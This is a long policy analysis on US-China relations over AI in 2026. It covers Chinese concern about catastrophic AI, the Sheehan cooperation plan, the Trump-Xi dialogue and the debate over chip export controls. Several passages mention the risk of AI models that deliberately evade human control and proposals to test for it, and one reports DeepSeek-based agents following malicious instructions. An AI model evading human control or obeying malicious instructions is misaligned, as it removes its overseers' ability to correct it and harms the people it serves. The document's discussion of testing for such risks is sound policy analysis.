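Sheehan argues that worry about catastrophic AI began among China's leading scientists and then spread to officials. In 2021 Gao Wen, who runs a major state-backed laboratory, co-wrote a paper on how recursive self-improvement in AGI could lead to an "intelligence explosion". He and his co-authors thought the result would be catastrophic unless people prepared countermeasures. Gao was then the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI. In 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, and the policy scholar Xue Lan co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They warned of human extinction and asked companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

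Sheehan argues that such people have more influence in China than they would in Washington, because academics fill the government's advisory bodies and business leaders are less willing to argue about policy in public. For example, an expert committee of the science ministry, which Xue chaired, wrote in 2021 that AI must always remain under human control, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the idea in October 2023.

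Chinese companies have also made safety commitments. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed an international set in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic set, promising to create safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, and be more open about what the models can do. The commitments are voluntary, and a few months before the companies signed the domestic set, Sheehan noted that China's leading AI companies published relatively little safety research.

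In the same 2024 article, Sheehan wrote that a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes would be a stronger sign of concern. China launched one six months later, in February 2025, as the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Researchers at IAPS had already found several government-linked bodies in China that each did part of a safety institute's job. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory test models, for example, while a national committee writes technical standards. CnAISDA connects such institutions and represents them abroad, but it cannot order a company to submit a model for testing or stop a release.

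The most recent evidence is an article on an "intelligence explosion" that *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, published in November 2026. The phrase had appeared five years earlier in Gao's technical paper. *Qiushi*'s editors answer to the Central Committee, so the article is stronger evidence than a scientific paper, though much weaker than a regulation.

Self-interest may be a better reason to expect action. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments from May 2026, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Chinese officials first reacted to Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, by suspecting hype or a pretext for denying China access. Then they began to worry that American companies would have such tools while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stayed exposed. Lee thinks this gives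 Beijing a real incentive to agree on rules about misuse and crisis communication. But a government can fear American AI in this way without worrying about what its own laboratories are building.

### The doubters' case

In 2024 CNAS published a report arguing that China has a weak safety culture and a habit of concealing accidents. There are many precedents. In 2003, for example, officials in Beijing hid the extent of the SARS epidemic until a military doctor exposed them. Local officials need good reports to be promoted, which gives them a motive to suppress bad news, so leaders in Beijing may learn of a disaster late. Even if Xi worries about AI, officials might not tell him when a model has done something alarming.

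Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department before joining CNAS, goes further. In *Red Lines* (2026), he calls China's AI governance "an instrument of political control" and denies that it is about safety in the Western sense. His evidence is mostly the rules themselves, which require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values", forbid content that subverts state power, and give the authorities access to training data. Developers must also pass a broadly defined security assessment before they offer a product to the public. A 2025 government framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among its safety risks. Remler also reports that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. DeepSeek had signed the December 2024 commitments, so those commitments may mean little in practice.

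Remler is largely right about the rules in force. Chinese regulators have spent far more effort on what chatbots say than on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. But his account of the 2025 framework is selective, because it also covers loss of human control over AI and misuse for weapons. It is hard to infer what officials believe from the DeepSeek result, which is evidence about one company's engineering.

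The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and the party's language, argues that Western researchers read their own meaning into Chinese texts. Someone who already worries about AI catastrophe finds *anquan* everywhere and concludes that Beijing shares the worry. This criticism is strongest against counts of documents that mention AI *anquan*, and weaker against readings of texts that use narrower terms. "Intelligence explosion" has no second meaning in censorship policy, and Gao's paper set out the mechanism. "Human control" is an intermediate case, because a party official might take it to mean control by the party.

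Chinese scientists' fear of catastrophe and the state's preoccupation with political content are both well documented, so analysts on each side can be right about different texts. Analysts still disagree about how far the scientists have persuaded the state.

### China's response to Amodei

Analysts drew opposite conclusions from China's reaction to an American proposal in September 2026. In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had said publicly that safety might require slower development. Some Chinese media reported this, and the government made no statement. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a plan for slowing down. He wrote that America could slow down only as far as its lead over "authoritarian regimes", chiefly the Chinese Communist Party, allowed. He repeated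 Anthropic's call for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese distillation, which he said would preserve that lead.

Within days a foreign ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering", and the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Some observers concluded that China had rejected any cooperation on safety, and the public statements of the government and its newspapers supported that conclusion.

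Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, think this reading is wrong. They say the official attacks were mostly about how Amodei described China and barely touched on the merits of slowing down. They argue that when a foreigner combines a technology proposal with an attack on the party, the party will always answer the attack. They found a lot of fairly factual coverage in the wider Chinese technology press, where many sceptics questioned Amodei's motives and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told them privately that they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in slowing down as one response. Sheehan and Zhuang still describe the general mood as sceptical and say the Chinese policy community is not embracing the idea.

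The official silence in June and July fits Sheehan and Zhuang's explanation, since American calls for a slowdown drew no official anger until one came with demands for sanctions on China. The silence isn't conclusive, because the earlier calls drew no official support either. The private conversations are the most interesting part of their evidence but the hardest to check, because Sheehan and Zhuang do not name the speakers. Chinese experts who talk to an American think tank are also probably more open to cooperation than those who don't. Their evidence does establish that one angry press conference is a poor guide to how China would respond to an offer of a slowdown without the chip controls.

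### Sheehan's plan for cooperation

If concern about AI safety in China is real but limited, ambitious treaties are unlikely, but not talking at all would be a missed opportunity. Sheehan proposes a middle course, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) starts from the premise that each country will make its AI safer only for its own security, and that it will make the most important decisions at home. Binding agreements with real penalties are probably impossible for now, and his plan treats them as a bonus.

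He also assumes that nobody yet knows how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful, so it matters more that the United States and China each get better at the technical work than that they adopt the same rules. An AI catastrophe in one country could cross borders, so Americans would benefit if Chinese developers made fewer mistakes.

Sheehan therefore argues for sharing testing methods. The two sides could compare how they test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. He admits that testing for a dangerous ability can come close to building it. His rule is to share techniques that add much more safety than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. Where the technical details are too sensitive to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

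The talks would also give each government some idea of what the other is doing. Without that, each will assume the other is racing ahead with no precautions. Sheehan doesn't expect either side to trust the other's promises, but he thinks experts can tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought hard about a risk, which is useful even though it doesn't guarantee that they will act.

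Sheehan thinks the United States should not offer China chips in exchange for work on AI safety. Chinese companies and officials have to keep working on safety as models change, and he thinks they would do it badly if it were merely a concession to a foreign power. He advises American negotiators to walk away if chips are all their Chinese counterparts want.

Civil aviation offers a precedent for much of this. Chinese airlines had a terrible safety record in the early 1990s. China's regulators then worked with American officials and Boeing, and flying in China became about as safe as flying in the United States. Neither government had to trust the other's intentions in general. However, the comparison overstates the case for cooperation on AI, because airliner crashes are public and a company can keep a failed safety test to itself.

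### Objections from both sides

Critics of such talks worry that they will leak American know-how. Sheehan's rule reduces the danger but is difficult to apply, since nobody can measure in advance how much a technique will add to safety or capability. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former American officials expect talks to also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a fair answer for conversations about policy, but in detailed tests of, say, biological capabilities, the side that knows more risks giving away more.

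Audrye Wong, a political scientist who studies Chinese influence abroad, objects that talks can help Beijing gain influence. Remler's work gives this some support. He describes a long campaign to make the United Nations the centre of AI governance, where China can gather support from developing countries, and he thinks Beijing leaves "AI safety" undefined abroad to conceal what it means at home. Chinese officials are open about their aim for the UN. When asked in September 2026 whether talks with Washington were enough, a foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted the UN to be the "main channel", as reported in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Wong's objection applies more strongly to grand joint statements than to closed meetings of engineers, which give Beijing little to show third countries.

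Others object that nobody can verify what China reports. Sheehan designed his plan to work without verification, since each side is supposed to act for its own reasons. But without verification, the plan can do little to stop a race. An American company that wanted to delay a model would need to know that its Chinese competitors were delaying theirs, and it would not learn that from even a well-informed conversation in Geneva or Beijing.

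Some people find Sheehan's aims too modest. Jeffrey Prescott, in a Carnegie commentary, wrote that Trump's summit with Xi may be remembered as a "fatal blunder" because the leaders chose ceremony over action on AI. Triolo, in the DigiChina collection, would go beyond exchanging information and consider including China in shared defences against AI-assisted hacking. Sheehan concedes that his approach may prove insufficient and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. They may not have time to do so if recursive self-improvement is close.

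Amodei would rely on a large American lead, which he thinks would give American laboratories room to slow down. Ding doubts that a large lead makes AI safer. A laboratory a year ahead of China can spend that year on testing or on building the next model, and its closest competitor is usually another American company. A Chinese laboratory that was falling behind might also take more risks to catch up. Amodei is right that a lead makes slowing down easier, but it doesn't give laboratories a reason to slow down.

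### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two presidents met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The White House's account of the May visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already reported the agreement.

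The two countries have held the dialogue at least once. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesman as confirming on 24 September that it took place during the latest round of trade talks in the United States. It was the first meeting of a new series, but officials of the two countries had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Starting the new series during a negotiation over tariffs and trade is awkward for Sheehan's plan, which is to keep safety apart from bargaining over chips.

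On the same day, Xi told Trump that the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese record, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The governments then published nearly identical commitments to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com quotes them side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text used "AI" throughout. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House described "super intelligence" as an agreed term.

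Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. A channel also works only if both sides answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

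The results of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November are less certain, because the evidence comes from press reports and an interview. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports agreement on guardrails without describing any, and says that Washington had tightened controls on AI chips just before the meeting. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the day after the meeting that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond Biden and Xi's affirmation in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no one could tell whether an army was complying unless a written text defined "involved". Trump opposed global AI rules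 at the Shenzhen gathering, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The second round of the dialogue had not yet taken place on 17 November, and it is unclear whether officials held it before the month ended.

### Chinese actions that would settle the dispute

Analysts would learn much more from a binding rule than from another speech about human control. China already registers and tests models before release. If regulators added mandatory tests of whether a model would help with biological weapons or try to evade human control, and could delay a model that failed, Remler's description of the system as political control would no longer be adequate. The best evidence would be a delay that cost a leading Chinese company money and had nothing to do with political content.

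CNAS's charge of concealment needs a different test. Chinese officials could answer it by using the new channel to report a serious accident involving a Chinese model before foreigners discovered it. If Beijing kept quiet about such an accident and outsiders learned of it from a leak, doubters would have an example of concealment from AI itself, rather than only examples from epidemics.

Foreign researchers can look for evidence of whether Beijing takes AI safety seriously without relying on official statements, by downloading each new Chinese open-weight model and testing its safeguards. Developers cannot recall these models after release, so a government worried about catastrophic misuse would want to check the most capable ones beforehand. If Chinese developers kept publishing models with dangerous biological or hacking abilities and weak safeguards, and regulators did nothing, that would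 be strong evidence against the view that the scientists' concern has influenced policy.

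## Whether chip export controls work, and the military case for them

While the two governments discuss AI safety, Washington continues to restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy. It defends these limits mainly on military grounds. When the Commerce Department widened the controls in October 2022, it said that China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces.

### The military argument

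Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, which CNAS published in 2017, introduced many English-language readers to the PLA's idea of "intelligentized" warfare. Chinese strategists expected AI to change war as much as computer networks had, by speeding up intelligence, planning and command. Some imagined a "singularity" at which combat would become too fast for people to follow, so commanders would have to leave decisions to machines.

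Kania worked largely from Chinese military writing, which is better evidence of what officers hoped for than of what the army could do. Gregory Allen drew on conversations with Chinese officials for a 2019 CNAS report, *Understanding China's AI Strategy*. He found that they thought AI essential to military power but feared an arms race. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre of CNAS argued that data, compute, talent and institutions would decide which country led. He considered compute a particular American strength because China depended on foreign chips.

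In 2021 CSET researchers found 343 AI contracts among some 66,000 PLA purchasing records from 2020, and estimated that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. The next year they identified 97 individual AI chips in such records, nearly all designed by American companies. In 2025 CSET's McFaul, Bresnick and Chou examined 2,857 AI contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and universities with military ties were the leading suppliers, but many of the winners were young private firms.

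In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (2026), Triolo doubts that any of this justifies the controls. He says there is no evidence that any army has gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model. Ding adds that China's military-civil fusion lags behind American practice, and Triolo notes that it is American AI companies that have openly partnered with their country's armed forces.

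Triolo sets a high standard, since an army can benefit from faster intelligence analysis or better hacking even if no single system is decisive. But the purchasing records don't help the case for controls much either, because an army that needs a few hundred chips can smuggle them. Limits on the total number of chips matter to the PLA mainly if it needs frontier models, which take tens of thousands of chips to train.

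### How the controls grew

The policy began under the first Trump administration, which cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American parts in April 2018. The administration also kept SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, from getting the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits. In 2020 it stopped TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from manufacturing the designs of Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. According to Allen's Senate testimony of December 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Huawei had launched an AI chip made with 7-nanometre technology in mid-2019, and Nvidia did not sell one until 2020.

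Chinese writers were frank about these weaknesses. Soon after the ZTE ban, Science and Technology Daily ran 35 articles on technologies that China could not make. Ben Murphy of CSET later analysed the articles for English readers. In *China's Quest for Foreign Technology* (2021), William Hannas of CSET and Didi Kirsten Tatlow described how China acquires the technology it lacks, often by means short of spying, such as investment, joint research and recruiting scientists abroad. Export controls block the simpler route of buying the technology.

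In October 2022 the Biden administration extended the restrictions from particular companies to all of China. The new rules covered powerful chips, the equipment to make them, and the help Americans could give to advanced Chinese factories. Nvidia designed weaker chips that complied, and officials tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia then produced the H20, which turned out to be very good at inference (running a finished model). The second Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, but later allowed it again in return for a share of the revenue.

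### The rules in force

In 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, issued the two most important current rules.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and covers Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. Officials previously presumed they would refuse licences to sell these chips to China, but now decide case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance" below 21,000. This measure is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the H200 scores about 15,800. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders and that shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American users. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely,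 and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

The day before, President Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the chips must be tested in the United States, so those bound for China pass through American customs.

The second rule closes a large gap. Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not legally import by using a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units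 of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so a Chinese company can still rent chips to choose which videos or products to show people. It requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

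Few licensed chips seem to have reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences that BIS granted between December 2025 and May 2026. The records mark all of them as approved but not shipped. Beijing was also limiting imports. It let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s only in August, and most of the chips Washington allowed each company had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products in the quarter ending 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

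### The case for controls

Supporters argue that compute is America's largest advantage and the easiest one to protect. Lennart Heim, known for his work on compute at GovAI and RAND, stresses the total quantity of compute, because a country with more chips can run more experiments, serve more users and deploy more AI agents, even if both countries have models of similar quality. In line with this, CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* proposes judging controls by the gap in compute rather than by what happens to the chip industry.

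Allen relies on what Chinese executives say. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." In May 2025, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called limited computing resources the most severe problem and expected tighter controls to widen the gap with America in the short term. Although executives everywhere complain about regulation, these two had little reason to say publicly that an American policy was hurting them.

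The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated how selling China the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, would affect the American lead in AI computing power. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues calculated that if Washington banned all exports in 2026 and nobody smuggled chips, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China that year. If Washington allowed B30A sales, the United States would gain less than four times as much. Sales on the largest scale they considered, including comparable chips from other American companies, would put China slightly ahead.

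In a 2025 CNAS report, Tim Fist, one of the co-authors, and Erich Grunewald estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They recommended that chips be able to verify their own location. More recent figures suggest a larger problem. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say their data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China, which would be several hundred thousand chips or more, depending on the model.

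Supporters see smuggling as a reason to enforce the rules better. Smuggling also makes the policy harder to judge so far, because Chinese laboratories have never worked under the controls as written.

### Would China have done it anyway?

Critics say controls backfire by pushing China to make its own chips. Allen answers that China's greatest progress came in industries where America applied no controls. China dominates solar cells and the equipment for making them. In electric cars, Tesla helped build the supply chain that its Chinese competitors now use, and Tesla's Shanghai factory gets more than 95% of its parts from local suppliers.

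These examples disprove the idea that selling to China keeps it dependent, but they don't show that controls would have stopped Chinese progress. Allen says this too, and thinks the complexity of a technology predicts that progress better than whether there are controls.

Allen also asks what would happen if America sold China nuclear submarines. By the critics' logic, the sales would fund American research and discourage Chinese shipbuilders, so America's lead would grow. Allen argues that China would instead buy the submarines, copy them as fast as it could and keep supporting its own shipyards.

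The comparison works better for chipmaking machines, Allen's main concern, than for finished chips. Engineers can learn a lot from taking apart a machine, but the design of an H200 is of limited use to a country that cannot manufacture it. Also, private companies buy most AI chips. Many would prefer Nvidia's, and Huawei loses the orders they place with Nvidia.

Allen concedes that controls made China want self-sufficiency more. The ZTE ban alarmed Chinese leaders and companies. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people, including staff from its suppliers, work on removing American technology from its production because it feared future controls, although no significant ones applied to it yet. Allen distinguishes the desire for self-sufficiency from the ability to achieve it, which depends on technology that China still lacks.

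### The case against controls

Triolo objects that the US government never compared the costs and benefits of the controls before imposing them in October 2022. Supporters say the controls have slowed Chinese AI, but Triolo asks what exactly they have slowed, since Chinese laboratories keep releasing better models.

He can point to many drawbacks. Chinese companies replaced American equipment with domestic products, and some Chinese toolmakers now compete with American ones abroad. American firms lost sales that would have paid for research, and they could no longer see what was happening inside Chinese factories once the rules forced them to withdraw their staff. He cites a 2024 New York Federal Reserve study that found export controls impose significant costs on the companies whose technology they are supposed to protect.

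Triolo considers Beijing's retaliation an even bigger drawback of the chip controls. On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earth elements and for the magnets made from them. It announced wider controls in October, then suspended them. American missile guidance systems contain such magnets, and Triolo thinks alternatives are years away. So the chip controls, which were meant to weaken China's army, may make it harder to supply the American military. The April restrictions may also have been a response to tariffs, since Trump had announced sweeping new ones two days earlier. But Beijing had been preparing its licensing system since 2022, and Triolo attributes that preparation to the chip controls.

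Triolo prefers a "sliding scale" to seeking the largest possible lead. The government would regularly raise the performance limit as technology improved, so that American companies could sell older chips while the best ones stayed restricted. He thinks fixed limits become outdated. The 2022 rules treated 16- and 14-nanometre chips as advanced when the leading factories were already making 7- and 5-nanometre ones.

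The Asia Society, which published Triolo's essay, also published a direct reply, *America's Technology Siege Is Working*. The reply points out that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, long before the controls, and says that Triolo has the effects backwards because the controls forced Chinese companies to use worse products at a critical time. SMIC's most advanced process costs an estimated 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and reportedly yields about a third as many working chips. The reply also rejects the claim that older chips are harmless, because a company can serve millions of customers with large numbers of mediocre chips.

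IFP adds that making H200s for China would use scarce factory capacity and memory that would otherwise go mostly to American customers. BIS's January rule requires exporters to certify that this won't happen, which is hard to do when suppliers have more orders than they can fill.

The H200 rule was close to the sliding scale that Triolo wanted, and Beijing responded by restricting purchases. That supports the view that China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington sells it. Triolo's defenders could reply that after several years of changing rules, Beijing had good reason not to rely on American chips. Both may be true, in which case relaxing the controls now would undo only part of the harm they caused.

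Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, takes a middle position. He thinks controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He would combine narrow restrictions with more investment in American innovation.

### What DeepSeek implied for controls

DeepSeek released R1 a week after the Biden administration published a plan to ration AI chips worldwide. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes how American policy swung within days from extreme confidence to self-doubt.

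Opponents of export controls took R1 as evidence that the controls had failed, or had even encouraged Chinese engineers to be more efficient. Supporters had two answers. Heim argued at the time that controls take years to have their full effect. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's H800, which was legal to sell to China until October 2023, and the much larger American data centres were still under construction. The Asia Society's reply to Triolo accepts that DeepSeek built an excellent model with little compute, but says that offering such a model to the whole world is much harder. Z.ai, for instance, had so few chips for its coding product that it cut daily new sign-ups to 20% of their previous level.

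The argument about serving customers is convincing, and Z.ai's rationing is what one would expect from a chip shortage. Heim's argument about delay was reasonable in January 2025 but is harder to defend now. By 2026, three years after the H800 ban was first drafted, Chinese models were still only about six months behind. Either smuggled and rented chips made up for much of the shortage, or compute matters less to the quality of the best model than supporters of the controls thought.

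### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, estimates how different policies would change the gap in compute. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad.

In the permissive scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. The American lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to 5 or 3 times by 2030, depending on how well China's chip industry does. In the strict scenario, Washington stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. This raises the 2027 lead from 6 to 12 times. By 2030 the lead is 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 times if it grows quickly.

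Some simple arithmetic explains why Chinese production matters so much in the strict scenario. Suppose that America has 100 units of compute in 2030 in every case, which is a simplification. Rhodium's ratios then give China these amounts:

| Chinese chip production | Permissive policy | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 20 units (US lead of 5 times) | 6 units (17 times) |
| Grows quickly | 33 units (3 times) | 20 units (5 times) |

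Fast growth adds about 14 units under either policy. Under strict enforcement, China has almost no compute except its own chips, so those 14 units more than triple its total. Under the permissive policy, it already has about 14 units of foreign compute, so the same growth makes less difference.

The table also helps show where Allen and Triolo disagree. If Chinese production grows at the same rate whatever Washington does, strict enforcement always leaves China with less. But if strict enforcement makes production grow quickly, and a permissive policy would keep it slow, the American lead in 2030 is 5 times under either policy, and enforcement would have gained Washington nothing by then.

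Allen's side has the better evidence for the next few years, because Chinese chipmakers lack supplies more than customers. Epoch AI, a research group, identifies high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's main bottleneck. This memory feeds data to the processor, and an AI chip without enough of it is of little use. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year and to remain three to four years behind in per-chip performance until at least 2030. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes generous assumptions about Huawei's output, including four million chips in 2027, and still expects the computing power Huawei produces to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Extra orders cannot quickly fix a shortage of memory and equipment, though the profits could eventually pay for new factories.

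The value of an early lead depends on how soon AI has large effects. The most certain benefit of strict enforcement comes in 2027, which would matter enormously if recursive self-improvement were close. Ding expects the main effects of AI to take decades. If he is right, a few extra years of lead are worth little, while lost sales, rare-earth restrictions and a stronger Chinese chip industry could last much longer.

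Goujon and Reynolds think that fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House will probably keep policy between the two scenarios. In November 2026 the government restricted rented compute but left the January rule on H200 sales in place.
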